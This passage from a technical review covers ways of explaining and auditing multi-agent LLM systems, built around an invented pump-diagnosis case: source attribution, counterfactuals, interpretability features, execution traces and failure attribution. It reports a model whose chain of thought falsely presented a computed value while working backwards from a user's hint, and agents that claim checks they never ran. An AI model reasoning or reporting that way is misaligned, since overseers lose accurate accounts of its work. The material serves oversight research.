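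Sources can also influence an answer without being cited in it. In *ProvenAI*, Faizan and Alharthi (2026) removed ten retrieved documents one at a time for a question about two film directors. Removing any of seven uncited documents changed the output, and one cited document had only a weak effect. This is a single example, and the count of seven is inflated because any change in wording added to the score and the threshold was set so that about half of the documents would normally pass it. The method can still usefully flag a document as influential but uncited, which would be the right label for the shift note.

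A cited source may not support the claim it is attached to. *Cited but Not Verified* (2026) examined research reports by 14 models and found that the links usually worked and led to relevant pages, but that factual accuracy was the weakest point for every provider. Buyers should also check what an attribution tool measures, because its name may not make this clear. *MaxShapley* (2025) calculates Shapley values at less than 7% of the cost of a standard approximation, but it credits each source according to how well it supports the answer's main points and does not measure the source's influence on the model.

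A citation shows the operator where to check an answer. This is valuable because a technician who opens the manual at the right page may notice that the symptoms do not match. The operator should not assume, however, that the answer is based on the cited source.

### An assistant tied to a checked graph

*Trustworthy-by-Design Generative AI Assistants for Industrial Troubleshooting* (Jadhav, Papadakis and Baryannis, 2026) describes a troubleshooting assistant whose answers cite facts that experts have already checked. The University of Huddersfield built it with a manufacturer of made-to-order products. The manufacturer's knowledge was scattered across manuals, diagrams, emails and the memories of experienced staff.

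The assistant relies on a knowledge graph, a network of facts such as which component can have which fault. Language models extract candidate facts from the company's documents, following a human-designed scheme of permitted types. Experts then check each fact against the source document and correct or reject it if necessary. At the time of the study, the graph had 1,033 items and 1,059 links and covered only part of the documentation.

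Seven agents answer questions from the graph. One compares the user's assumptions with it, so that a wrong premise does not pass straight into the answer. Another retrieves facts, and the last writes the reply and cites the items it used. The retrieval agent first looks for items similar in meaning to the question, and can then follow the links outwards from them. An expert asked 20 questions to compare the options:

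| Retrieval method | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Similarity only | 12 of 20 |
| Following links for 2 steps | 15 of 20 |
| Following links for 4 steps | 17 of 20 |
| Following links for 6 steps | 16 of 20 |

Following the links seems to help, but 20 questions are too few to show whether two, four or six steps work best. In a further evaluation on complex questions, experts rated 48 of 71 answers fully correct and 15 completely wrong. All the incorrect answers were also incomplete, which suggests that the retrieval agent missed some facts.

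The results of Jadhav and colleagues fall short of their claim that citing the graph guarantees an answer grounded in verified rules. A language model still writes the final text, and it can leave out a fact, combine facts wrongly or cite one that had no effect on the answer. The evaluation did not remove cited facts to see whether the answers changed, and the researchers have not yet tested whether the explanations help users. The graph does give operators something better to check, because a citation leads to a short statement that an expert has approved. An expert who finds an error can correct it without retraining the model.

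### Counterfactual explanations

A counterfactual explanation states the smallest change to the input that would have changed the decision. If $f$ is the system's decision and $d$ measures how different two inputs are, the explanation for an input $x$ is the altered input

$$x' = \arg\min_{z}\; d(x, z) \quad \text{such that} \quad f(z) \neq f(x)$$

For P-101, the engineer could add a suction-pressure reading to the recorded case and vary it. Suppose the agent diagnoses bearing wear at 1.6 bar and cavitation at 0 bar. The engineer tries the midpoint, keeps the half of the range in which the diagnosis changes, and repeats. After five rounds, the engineer knows the switching point to within 0.05 bar. Because the agent's output varies, each round might use the most common diagnosis in 20 runs, for a total of 100 runs. If the switch comes at about 0.6 bar, the system can display: "Bearing wear.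 If the suction pressure were below 0.6 bar, the diagnosis would be cavitation."

An operator can often use such a sentence at once, because it names one thing to check and a value to compare it with, and the operator doesn't need to know how the model works. If the gauge shows 0.3 bar, the operator knows that the system would have reached a different diagnosis with that reading. With only a list of influences, operators would have to rely on their own knowledge of pumps to work out what could quickly show the advice to be wrong. The sentence can also cover evidence that the agent never received, provided that somebody thought to include it in the search. A hundred runs may take too long during an alarm, so engineers would probably have to prepare the thresholds for common faults in advance.

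Someone has to define $d$, and there is no obvious way to decide whether deleting a shift note is a smaller change than lowering a pressure by 0.5 bar. Several changes may each be enough, and an operator who sees only one of them may assume that nothing else mattered. An automatic search can also find changes that are small but useless, such as a different punctuation mark in the alert.

Correlated readings are a particular problem in a plant. Suction pressure, flow and motor current move together, so a search that lowers only the pressure may produce a combination of readings that could not occur. Engineers can learn little from the agent's response to such a case about how it would respond to a real one. They can avoid this problem by taking the altered values from past records of the same pump or from a simulation.

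Operators could also mistake a statement about the system for one about the pump. Even if the system would not have recommended a stop with a higher flow reading, raising the flow would not necessarily make the pump safe to run.

The sentence must come from actual runs of the model. A model can write one on request, but that would be another self-explanation. Mayne and colleagues tested such requests in an earlier study, *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries* (2025). The models usually proposed changes much larger than necessary. When told to keep the change minimal, they usually proposed ones that did not alter their decision.

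### Features inside the model

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of a network's internal computation. The first difficulty is that the numbers in a model's vectors have no labels, as described earlier. A single number helps represent many unrelated ideas, so reading the numbers one by one is of little use.

A sparse autoencoder is a second, simpler network that rewrites these vectors in more readable units, called features. Researchers usually proceed as follows:

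1. They run the language model on a large amount of text and record the vector $h$ that one of its layers produces for each token.
2. They train the autoencoder to rebuild each vector from a long list of fixed directions $d_k$, using as few of them as possible: $h \approx b + \sum_k a_k d_k$, where $b$ is a constant and most of the strengths $a_k$ are zero.
3. They read the passages in which a feature is strongest and give it a label.
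4. They raise or lower the feature inside the language model and see whether the output changes as the label would suggest.

Templeton, Conerly and colleagues at Anthropic applied this method to Claude 3 Sonnet in *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2024), with up to 34 million features. One feature responded to the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and in pictures. When the researchers raised it far above its normal strength, the model began to describe itself as the bridge. This was good evidence that the feature affected the output and was not just correlated with it. However, the reconstruction accounted for only about 65% of the variation in the vectors, so the features missed much of the model's activity.

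An attribution graph shows how a model's active features lead to its output on a single prompt, which a list of those features does not show. To build the graph, researchers replace parts of the model with a stand-in made of features, calculate how much each active feature contributes to later features and to the output, and discard the weak connections. They then test the remaining graph by changing features in the original model.

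*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), by Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic, applied attribution graphs to Claude 3.5 Haiku. When the model was asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the graph led from Dallas to Texas and then to Austin. Replacing the Texas features with those for California changed the answer to Sacramento.

Another of their cases closely resembles the shift note. A user asked for help with a calculation that involved the cosine of a large number, and said they had got 4. The model's chain of thought gave a value for the cosine as if the model had worked it out. The graph showed that the model had started from the user's 4 and worked backwards to a value that would produce it, which a reader could not have learned from the chain of thought.

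The same researchers reported that the method gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Anthropic added that a person could need several hours to analyse a prompt of a few dozen words. A diagnosis agent may receive thousands of words of manuals and notes. The graphs also took the model's attention as given, so they could not explain why it drew on one passage rather than another, which is often what an engineer most wants to know.

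Progress since then has been mixed. In December 2025, Google DeepMind published sparse autoencoders and related tools for its open-weight Gemma 3 models, so engineers who use those models don't have to train their own. But earlier that year, its researchers had reported that autoencoder features were worse at detecting harmful requests than a much simpler classifier trained directly on the model's vectors. Sun's July 2026 thesis describes newer work that compares chains of thought with internal features, and cautions that a match with selected features may cover only part of the computation.

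A plant cannot apply the method to a closed model, because the method needs the model's weights and only the vendor has them. Specialists also have to label the features and judge whether the labels are right. A wrong label is easy to believe because it turns the graph into a readable story. Zhu and colleagues point out that explaining each component of a pipeline separately does not explain why the pipeline failed.

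The operator therefore cannot use internal features to answer any of their questions in time to be useful. These features are more promising for vendors and researchers, who can use them to find out whether a model tends to work backwards from a suggested answer. For a single diagnosis, rerunning the agent without the note takes far less effort and can also be done with a closed model.

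## Execution traces as explanations

To rerun the diagnosis agent without the shift note, an engineer needs a record of the agent's original input, which the execution trace provides. The trace covers every agent and tool call, so it can also reveal what an analysis of one output would miss, such as a reading that no agent requested.

### A run as a sequence

A classifier computes one output from one input, $y = f(x)$, and an explanation of it identifies the parts of $x$ that mattered to $y$. An agent acts many times before it finishes. Chaduvula, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *From Features to Actions*, write its run as a sequence:

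$$s_0 \xrightarrow{\;a_0,\;o_0\;} s_1 \xrightarrow{\;a_1,\;o_1\;} s_2 \longrightarrow \cdots \longrightarrow s_T$$

Here $s_t$ is the state at step $t$, $a_t$ is the action the agent takes, which may be a tool call, and $o_t$ is the observation that comes back. The next state includes the latest action and observation, so earlier steps partly determine the input to each step.

A diagnosis can therefore be reasonable given its input and still be wrong because of an earlier search. Attribution at the diagnosis step would divide the influence between the shift note and the vibration spectrum but would not trace the error to that search. An explanation of the final output alone would also not show why an agent chose a tool, abandoned a strategy or failed to recover from an error, which Chaduvula and colleagues give as examples of what people want to know about a run.

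Errors are also more likely in long runs. If each step had a 2% chance of an error that no later step corrected, a 50-step run would have a 64% chance of containing at least one such error. Zhu and colleagues warn that minor errors early in a plan can cascade through the tasks that depend on it.

A short trace of the run for pump P-101 might look like this. The details are invented.

| Step | State (what the agent has) | Action | Observation |
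|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Monitoring agent: alarm limits for P-101 | Reads the last 24 hours of vibration | Vibration above the limit |
| 1 | Retrieval agent: the alert | Searches for "P-101 vibration" | Shift note (relevance 0.91), vibration spectrum (0.78) |
| 2 | Diagnosis agent: alert, note and spectrum | Writes "Bearing wear" | Message reaches the planning agent |
| 3 | Planning agent: "Bearing wear" | Writes "Stop P-101 within 12 hours" | Operator approves at 14:32 |

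An engineer can see from these four rows that the only search was for "P-101 vibration", that no agent requested the suction pressure, and that the planning agent worked from two words. But to notice the missing request, the engineer has to know already that suction pressure matters, because a log doesn't record requests that agents didn't make.

### What to record

*Transparency in Agentic AI* (Raza, Radwan and colleagues) lists what should be visible in an agent: its goals, beliefs, plans, memory, policies, tool inputs and outputs, and outcomes. Software can log some of these directly, such as tool inputs. An agent's beliefs are harder to record because usually the only evidence of them is what the agent writes and does.

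OpenTelemetry is an open-source standard for recording how software runs. Its conventions for generative AI standardize the names of the fields in these records, so that one vendor's tool can read another's logs. Each operation, such as a tool call, is recorded as a span. The table combines OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* and *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans*.

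| Information | Does the software record it by default? |
|---|---|
| Agent's name and version | Yes, if available |
| Model requested, and model that actually answered | Yes, if available |
| Name of each tool and an identifier for each call | Yes, if available |
| What the agent sent to a tool, and the result | No |
| Search query and retrieved documents | No |
| Instructions, input messages and output messages | No |
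| Approval by a person | No field exists |

The two model fields are useful because a customer may request a model by a general name and get a particular version. An engineer who wants to repeat a step needs to know the exact version.

With the default settings, the log for P-101 would show that four agents ran, which models they used, and that a search and a sensor reading took place, but it would not contain the shift note or the diagnosis. Message content is left out by default because it is often large and sensitive, and a shift note may well name a worker. For systems in use where volume or sensitivity is a concern, OpenTelemetry recommends storing the content separately, with its own access controls, and putting a reference to it in the log. A plant that does this has to keep the log and the stored content for the same length of time.

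Even the optional fields can leave gaps. The entry for a retrieved document needs only an identifier and a relevance score, so if somebody later corrects the shift note, the identifier may lead to the new wording. Recording the full input messages avoids this unless the software shortens them, which the conventions allow. Logging systems also often keep only a sample of their records to save space. A sample may be enough to find a recurring fault, but it may not include the run that stopped the pump, which an auditor would need.

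The most serious gap for an auditor is the lack of a field for approvals. *The OTel GenAI Spec Has an Implicit Reader*, a commentary by the company TinyFish, argues that the conventions suit a developer looking for bugs and offer no way to tie an approval to the action it authorised. The full list of fields in OpenTelemetry's *Gen AI* has none for this purpose. A plant can add its own field, but other tools will not recognise it.

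The conventions are also unfinished. They moved to a separate repository in June (Datadog, *OpenTelemetry News*, 2026), and that repository had no official release as of 21 August (TrueFoundry, *OpenTelemetry GenAI Semantic Conventions*, 2026). Field names may still change, so a plant should store the version of the conventions with each log.

### Checking runs against a rubric

Chaduvula and colleagues compared attribution with having a reader check the trace against a rubric, a fixed list of rules that a good run should satisfy.

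The researchers first tested attribution on a task that suits it, sorting job advertisements into IT and non-IT. They altered the data slightly and checked whether the same words still ranked as most important. The rank correlation, where 1 means an identical order, was 0.86 for a simple classifier that adds up a weight for each word and 0.61 for a small neural network. This tests only consistency, because a method can produce the same unfaithful ranking every time.

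They then collected traces from two agents. One handled 50 airline customer-service tasks using o4-mini, and the other handled 33 web-research tasks using GPT-4.1, both old models by now. GPT-5 read each trace without being told whether the run had succeeded, and marked which of six rules it had violated. These are the results for the airline tasks:

| Rule | Violated in failed runs | Violated in successful runs |
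|---|---|---|
| Keep track of the state consistently | 52.6% | 19.4% |
| Act in line with the goal | 63.2% | 41.9% |
| Follow a coherent plan | 21.1% | 12.9% |
| Notice errors and recover | 68.4% | 67.7% |
| Choose suitable tools | 26.3% | 29.0% |
| Use tools correctly | 31.6% | 45.2% |

Inconsistent state tracking, in which an agent's understanding of the situation no longer matches the facts, was 2.7 times as common in failed runs as in successful ones. For example, a planning agent might keep assuming that a pump is running after it has tripped. Runs with this problem succeeded 37.5% of the time, compared with 73.5% for runs without it.

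These figures come from only 50 runs. The percentages correspond to 10 of 19 failed runs and 6 of 31 successful ones, although the paper elsewhere reports 22 failures and 28 successes. If a rule were unrelated to failure, a difference this large would still arise about 3% of the time. With six rules, the probability that at least one would show such a difference by chance could be as high as 16%.

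The pattern did not recur in the web tasks, where state tracking was inconsistent in 45% of the failed runs and in one of the two successful ones. The paper instead emphasizes that poor tool choice occurred only in failed runs. This could be chance, since 18 of the 33 runs had no poor tool choice, and two runs picked at random would both be among those 18 29% of the time.

The last row of the airline table shows that incorrect tool use was more common in successful runs than in failed ones, perhaps because the agents in successful runs attempted more with their tools. So an engineer who finds a broken rule in the trace of a failed run may not have found the cause of the failure.

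To apply attribution to the agents, the researchers scored each airline run yes or no on six rules. They trained a simple model to predict success from these scores and used SHAP, a method that estimates Shapley values, to find which scores influenced its predictions. Goal alignment ranked first and state tracking second. The ranking described the runs as a group and did not show where any single run failed.

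This outcome was inevitable, because six marks contain no information about individual steps. SHAP also explained the simple model's predictions rather than the agent's actions. The experiment is therefore not evidence against the method of removing a document from an agent's input and rerunning the agent. The rubric identified which rules a particular run had broken, which is more useful to an engineer. But GPT-5 assigned the marks, and the study did not compare them with human judgements or test whether fixing a violation would have made the run succeed.

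A more practical idea in the same paper is the "minimal explanation packet", which combines an explanation with the evidence for it and a check on its reliability. For P-101, the explanation could be "The diagnosis depended mostly on the shift note". The evidence would be steps 1 and 2 of the trace, and the check would be the result of rerunning the agent without the note. A reader who doubts the explanation can go straight to the evidence.

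### From a trace to a written explanation

Real traces are much longer than four rows. Some of those that Vineis, Veglianti and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining AI Agents Through Execution Traces*, worked with exceeded 250,000 tokens together with the instructions for explaining them, about the length of several novels. The obvious shortcut is to give the trace to a language model and ask for a summary, but the summary may then contain claims that the trace does not support. Their method puts several checks between the trace and the text:

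1. Software converts the log into a standard sequence. It keeps what the agent wrote, such as its reflections and tool inputs, separate from what tools returned.
2. A language model splits the agent's goal into requirements that a reader could check one by one.
3. At each step, a language model judges whether the agent's next action treats a requirement as met. It also looks for evidence that the requirement really is met. Evidence is internal if it comes from the agent's own text and external if it comes from a tool or the environment. Every judgement must point to an entry in the trace.
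4. Conventional code checks these pointers and discards any judgement without a valid one.
5. The code compares the agent's behaviour with the evidence and gives each requirement one of eight labels.
6. A language model writes the explanation from the resulting report and may not add anything to it.

The eight labels cover every combination of behaviour and evidence:

| Agent acts as if the requirement is met | Internal evidence | External evidence | Label |
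|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Yes | Fully grounded |
| Yes | Yes | No | Self grounded |
| Yes | No | Yes | Externally grounded |
| No | No | No | Genuine gap |
| Yes | No | No | Ungrounded |
| No | Yes | No | Missed internal evidence |
| No | No | Yes | Missed external evidence |
| No | Yes | Yes | Missed recognition |

The last four labels indicate mismatches, which are included in the explanation. Suppose one requirement for P-101 is to rule out low suction pressure. The planning agent recommends a stop for bearing wear as if low pressure had been ruled out, but the trace contains no evidence about the pressure, so the label is "ungrounded". The explanation could then include the sentence "The agents did not check the suction pressure before recommending a stop", which is almost exactly what the operator needs to know.

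The method would produce this sentence only if the list of requirements included the pressure. In the experiments, a language model wrote the list from the user's goal alone, and a goal such as "find out why P-101 is vibrating" does not mention pressure. Engineers could write the lists for common faults in advance, but they would have more trouble with rare ones.

The "self grounded" label also deserves more suspicion than it gets in this method. If the diagnosis agent writes "suction pressure is normal" without having read the pressure, the method can count that sentence as internal evidence and not flag a mismatch. A plant would do better to treat the label as a warning whenever a sensor could have supplied the fact. It would also have to decide how to classify a message from another agent, which comes from outside the receiving agent but may be only a guess.

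### How well the method works

Vineis and colleagues ran the method on 548 traces of agents answering questions with the help of tools such as web search. For 32 of these traces, from 12 questions, people built their own structured reports to serve as a reference. The score is the share of the reference entries that the method reproduced, added up over all steps $t$:

$$\text{score} = \frac{\sum_t \text{entries matched at step } t}{\sum_t \text{entries in the reference at step } t}$$

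The comparison was with the same language model filling in the same form in a single attempt.

| Agent that produced the traces | Full method | Direct prompting |
|---|---|---|
| ReAct, which alternates reasoning and tool calls | 0.904 | 0.075 |
| Plan-and-act, which plans, acts and reflects | 0.842 | 0.057 |
| TRAIL, from an existing collection of traces | 0.644 | 0.046 |

The gap is wide partly because the score is strict. An entry counts as wrong if any detail differs from the reference, including the evidence it cites. If each entry has five details and errors in them are independent, a report that gets each detail right 60% of the time would score only 0.08, and one that gets each right 98% of the time would score 0.90. Direct prompting was clearly worse, but its score of 0.075 does not mean over 90% of what it produced was false. Some of the apparent errors may also be matters of judgement,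 since one person built each reference.

Human raters rejected 46% of the directly prompted explanations as unfaithful to the trace, but none of those from the full method. Yet they judged 73% of the directly prompted explanations reasonably complete, so an explanation can seem thorough and still describe the run inaccurately.

The structured report accounts for much of the improvement, because the writing step cannot restore what a report leaves out. When the researchers applied the same writing step to reports produced by direct prompting, the raters found 90% of the explanations faithful to those reports but only 48% sufficiently complete, compared with 94% for the full method.

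A language model was a poor substitute for the human raters in judging overall quality. It approved 83% of the directly prompted explanations, while people approved 22%. It judged faithfulness better when it could compare an explanation with the full method's report, and identified 14 of the 16 explanations that people had judged unfaithful. A plant that wants to check explanations automatically should therefore give the checking model a structured report rather than rely on its overall judgment.

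All the explanations came from a small model, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. The comparison is fair because both approaches used it, but a stronger model might summarise a trace much better unaided. Direct prompting produced no explanation for 99 of the 548 traces, even after 20 attempts each, in some cases because the trace was too long for the free service used in the study. The advantage of the full method could therefore be smaller with current leading models.

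Question answering also suits the method unusually well, because a question about two film directors splits into facts to find, whereas a fault diagnosis involves conflicting readings and causes that nobody has thought of. The method may score lower on incomplete logs, as it did on the TRAIL traces, which consist mainly of the agent's reasoning and contain no explicit calls to external tools. However, the human comparison included only eight of these traces.

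Vineis and colleagues use "faithful" in a narrower sense than Jacovi and Goldberg. Their explanations are faithful to the trace, meaning they correctly report what the log contains. If the diagnosis agent wrote a made-up reason during the run, an explanation could repeat it accurately and pass the test.

### Pipelines that leave intermediate results

Less reconstruction is necessary if the pipeline produces something inspectable at each stage. Zhu and colleagues argue that transparency should be part of an agent system's design from the start, and Pehlke and Jansen (2025), in *LLM Driven Processes to Foster Explainable AI*, give a worked example from logistics. Their pipeline follows an established method for analysing complicated systems, Vester's Sensitivity Model:

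1. One agent turns the user's question into a description of the system, its boundaries and at least five stakeholders.
2. An agent for each stakeholder proposes three to five factors, such as fuel prices.
3. Another agent merges duplicates and records which factors it merged.
4. A language model scores how strongly each factor affects every other, from 0 to 3, and whether it pushes the other up or down.
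5. Conventional code adds up the scores, assigns each factor a role and searches for feedback loops.
6. A final agent writes recommendations from these results.

The code uses two sums. A factor's active sum is the total of its effects on the others, and its passive sum is the total of their effects on it. The role depends on whether each sum is above the average for all factors:

| | Passive sum not above average | Passive sum above average |
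|---|---|---|
| Active sum above average | Active | Critical |
| Active sum not above average | Buffering | Reactive |

An active factor is a good place to intervene because it has a large effect on other factors and they have little effect on it. A manager who disagrees with the role assigned to fuel prices can look up the scores behind it, change one and recalculate. The explanation of this stage is faithful by construction, since the role is calculated from the scores. But the scores come from a language model, and Pehlke and Jansen state that they do not aim to make its internal computation transparent.

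The pipeline ran 100 times with GPT-5 on a question about transporting clothes from Shanghai to the Nordic countries. Its results were compared with those of a Swedish study in which people had used the same method. On average, the pipeline found 55.5% of the 26 factors in the human study, with a range of 23.1% to 80.8%. It did better on the 18 factors about the transport system itself (62.9%) than on the eight about the company's internal affairs (38.8%), which the question did not mention.

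The matching was fairly generous, since software compared the meanings of the factors' names, accepted a moderate similarity, and could match one broad factor to several narrower ones. But the human study reflects only one group's view, so a factor missing from it is not necessarily a mistake.

Variation between runs is a bigger concern for anyone who relies on the explanation. The intermediate results show how one run reached its recommendations, but another run on the same question may start from quite different factors. Even where the factors matched those in the human study, their roles agreed in only about 57% of cases. A factor just above the average can change from active to buffering if a single score falls by one point. Pehlke and Jansen point out that human workshops vary in the same way, which is plausible, but a manager would still want to see several runs before moving a warehouse.

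A language model acting as judge also gave the pipeline an average of 92.97 out of 100, compared with 93 for the human study. These scores are weak evidence that the analysis was right. The judge gave an average of 11.18 out of 14 for scenario design, even though the pipeline skips the method's scenario and simulation stages. The judge probably gave credit for scenario-like passages in the final text.

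Even when people can inspect results, there may be too many to read. With 20 factors, the matrix contains 380 scores. The evaluation did not check whether the final recommendations agreed with the matrix, so a careful reader would also have to check that.

### Choices that a trace cannot explain

A trace records what the agents received and did, but the reason for a choice still has to be inferred. According to the abstract of a talk at the Observability Summit (2026), OpenTelemetry's conventions cover what a model processed but not why an agent selected a particular tool. The speakers propose extra fields, including one for the agent's confidence in its selection. If the agent reports its own confidence, that figure is another self-explanation and needs the same scrutiny as any other.

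A trace can still narrow down the possible reasons. The retrieval agent for P-101 may have failed to request the suction pressure because it had no tool for reading it, or because it had one and did not use it. Fixing the first problem requires a new connection to the sensor, while fixing the second requires different instructions. OpenTelemetry has a field that lists the tools available to an agent, which would show which problem occurred, but most of the field's contents are optional and the software does not record the field by default.

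Traces can also disprove an agent's statements about its actions. If the diagnosis agent's chain of thought includes "I checked the suction pressure" but the complete trace contains no such reading, the statement is false. A trace cannot confirm a statement about motives, such as "I chose bearing wear because of the spectrum". It shows that the agent received both the spectrum and the shift note, but not which one led to the diagnosis.

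The engineer can separate the two by restoring the state at step 2 and repeating the removal test on the note. This requires the full text of the inputs and the same version of the model, which a vendor may have withdrawn by the time an auditor asks.

Changing an earlier step is harder. If the retrieval agent searches for "P-101 pressure" instead, it may request a flow reading that is missing from the trace because nobody took it during the original run. The engineer then needs historical data from the plant or a simulation of the pump to continue the run.

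## Responsibility among several agents

With a complete execution trace, an engineer can correct any step of the P-101 run and continue from there, but it is harder to know which step to correct. Failure attribution means identifying the agent and the step that made a multi-agent run fail. Responsibility here means causal responsibility, which the engineer uses to decide what to repair. Legal responsibility stays with people and companies.

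### The decisive error

Most work on the subject uses a definition by Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* Let $Z(\tau)$ be 1 if a run $\tau$ fails and 0 if it succeeds. Take a mistake that agent $i$ made at step $t$, replace it with a correct action, and call the new run $\tau^{(i,t)}$. The mistake is a decisive error if correcting it turns failure into success:

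$$Z(\tau) = 1 \quad \text{and} \quad Z(\tau^{(i,t)}) = 0$$

If several mistakes qualify, the earliest one counts as the cause of the failure.

Three mistakes may qualify in the pump case. The retrieval agent omitted the suction pressure, the diagnosis agent did not ask for it, and the planning agent did not check whether anyone had looked at it. Correcting any one of them might have led to a diagnosis of cavitation. By convention, the definition selects the retrieval agent because it acted first. This convention is sensible because later mistakes often follow from earlier ones, but the first mistake may not be the most useful one to fix. A better search would supply the pressure for this kind of fault. Requiring the planning agent to have certain readings before it recommends stopping a pump would also catch omissions in other searches, so the engineer may well prefer to fix the later step.

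The definition is also harder to apply when a failure has several sufficient causes. Suppose the diagnosis agent would have followed the shift note even if it had the pressure reading. Then either the missing reading or the undue weight on the note would have been enough to produce the wrong diagnosis. If the engineer supplies the reading and lets the agents continue, they still name the bearing, so the omission does not seem to be a decisive error. But Zhang and colleagues also adjust the actions after the corrected step "to ensure correctness". That would correct the diagnosis agent's error too, so the omission would count as decisive. *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (Liao, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) uses the same definition but lets the run unfold from the corrected step. This difference can change which agent the engineer repairs.

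*DCFA* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses a different rule for such cases. If no single correction would prevent the failure, it chooses the step whose correction would reduce the failure most. In one example, agents had to find a missing character in a computer program. A web-browsing agent returned incomplete definitions, a coordinating agent passed them on unchecked, and an assistant made up a solution from them. Correcting either of the first two steps would have helped without fully fixing the answer, so the method selected the made-up solution.

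In *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) look instead for the earliest step at which failure becomes inevitable, taking each agent's duties into account. If an agent whose job is to check the work misses an error, the failure belongs to that agent, because the run could still have been saved until then. If the planning agent for P-101 is instructed to verify the diagnosis, this rule assigns the failure to it rather than to the retrieval agent. A plant should be careful about applying the rule to people. The operator who approved the stop was the last one who could have caught the error, but also knew the least about how the agents had reached their recommendation.

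### Finding the error automatically

Zhang and colleagues also built Who&When, the benchmark used to compare most methods. It contains 184 failed runs from 127 multi-agent systems that answer questions by, for example, searching the web or reading files. Software assembled the teams of agents for 126 of the runs, which have at most 10 steps. The other 58 runs come from Magentic-One, a system designed by people, and have up to 130 steps.

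Three experts labelled the responsible agent and the decisive step in each run. This took them about 84 hours, or 27 minutes per run, which explains the interest in automation. They were unsure about 15% to 30% of their labels and settled these by discussion. Their guidelines depart from the formal definition. If several agents had made mistakes, the experts were to first choose the agent with the most serious one, and then a step by that agent. A high score on Who&When therefore shows agreement with the experts, who may not have chosen the earliest mistake whose correction would have made the run succeed.

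The simplest method is to give a language model the whole log and ask which agent caused the failure and at which step. Another is to reveal the log one step at a time and stop at the first step the model flags as wrong. This used about five times as many tokens on the long runs, and it seems poorly suited to omissions, because a search for "P-101 vibration" looks reasonable until its consequences appear later in the log.

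Liao and colleagues use a dependency graph, which shows which steps used information from which earlier ones. Their method, EMFA, works roughly as follows:

1. A language model finds the step at which the failure became visible, such as a wrong final answer.
2. It divides the log into subtasks and records what information passed from one step to another.
3. It traces the information back from the failure, then works forwards again and marks where an error entered, spread or was corrected.
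4. It looks separately for loops in which agents keep repeating an action without making progress.
5. It picks up to four candidate steps and judges whether correcting each one would have prevented the failure.

For P-101, the graph would trace the recommendation back through "Bearing wear" to the shift note and the search that found it. It would miss the suction pressure, which no agent passed on, because it follows only information passed between agents. EMFA also checks for omitted actions that were explicitly required, so it would be more likely to detect the gap if the agents' instructions called for a pressure reading.

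In the last step of EMFA, the model reasons about a hypothetical correction without applying it. A replay applies the correction and lets the agents continue, which provides better evidence but requires a system that can be run again.

Two other approaches look for errors without asking a model for a verdict. Zhu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *StepFinder*, train a small network that gives every step an error score, taking well under a second to score a short run. Oh, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Neglected Free Lunch from Post-training*, compare the probability of an agent's text under versions of a model from before and after reinforcement learning, and treat a step as suspect if it has become relatively less probable. They report that this comes close to the step-level accuracy of a method trained for the task. However, it needs probabilities from both versions, which customers of closed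 models can rarely get.

### How often the answer is right

*A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports recent figures for leading commercial models. The table combines them with results for the methods above, all on Who&When. The short runs have at most 10 steps, and the long runs are those of Magentic-One.

| Method | Source | Agent, short runs | Step, short runs | Agent, long runs | Step, long runs |
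|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | Liao and colleagues | 29.1% | 19.1% | 12.0% | 4.2% |
| GPT-4o, whole log at once | Liao and colleagues | 59.5% | 15.9% | 48.3% | 5.2% |
| GPT-4o with EMFA | Liao and colleagues | 66.7% | 50.0% | 74.1% | 32.8% |
| DCFA, average of six models | Wang, Wang and colleagues | – | 44.8% | – | 20.7% |
| StepFinder | Zhu, Wu and colleagues | – | 29.6% | – | 23.0% |
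| GPT-5.6 Terra, asked directly | Zheng and colleagues | 65.1% | 52.4% | 67.9% | 35.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.8, asked directly | Zheng and colleagues | 61.9% | 46.0% | 78.6% | 39.3% |
| Claude Opus 5, asked directly | Zheng and colleagues | 66.7% | 50.8% | 82.1% | 35.7% |

The rows are only roughly comparable. DCFA had the correct answer to each question, but EMFA did not. The percentages for the commercial models are consistent with test sets of only 63 short and 28 long runs, so the two Claude models differ by a single run in finding the step on long runs. EMFA's lead of 3.45 percentage points over the best earlier method on the long runs is two runs out of 58.

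Still, recent models asked directly do about as well as GPT-4o, a much older model, does with an elaborate graph. The graph may have helped partly by making up for a weak model. Liao and colleagues also tried EMFA with three newer open-weight models, and all three did worse than GPT-4o, identifying about 40% of steps correctly on the short runs. This suggests that they had tuned the method to GPT-4o. EMFA also contains rules for recurring disputes, such as whether whoever wrote a plan or the agent that carried it out is responsible. These rules may fit how the people who labelled Who&When assigned responsibility better than how a plant would assign it.

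Accuracy is much lower for steps than for agents, partly because there are more steps to choose from. A run may have four agents and a hundred steps, and a method that identifies the wrong step can still identify the right agent. Early errors are also hard to recognise because their effects appear only later. Chen and colleagues, testing on the Magentic-One runs in their own benchmark, found the right step in 52% of cases when it was in the last third of the run, but in only 8% when it was in the first third.

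The labels are another reason. Chen and colleagues measured their experts' agreement before they discussed the cases at 0.72 for agents and 0.64 for steps, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. Only one step counts as correct, although Liao and colleagues acknowledge that several can satisfy the definition. If the label named the search, a method that picked the diagnosis agent's failure to ask for the pressure would get no credit, even though the engineer could use that finding. The step-level figures therefore probably understate how useful the answers are, though these papers don't show by how much.

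### What fuller logs change

Who&When records what each agent wrote but not what it received. Chen and colleagues estimate that the missing inputs make reliable attribution impossible in at least 21% of its cases. A log of outputs for P-101 would contain "Bearing wear" but would not show that the diagnosis agent had no pressure reading.

Their benchmark, TraceElephant, was built to fix this. It has 220 failed runs from three systems, including Magentic-One and an agent that repairs software. The logs include each agent's full input and a description of the system, with its instructions, tools and code. Chen and colleagues had GPT-4o look through the logs with simple search tools, and removed parts of the information to see how much they mattered:

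| Information available | Right agent | Right step |
|---|---|---|
| Full log | 66% | 30% |
| No description of the system | 57% | 23% |
| No inputs | 56% | 19% |
| Outputs only | 54% | 17% |

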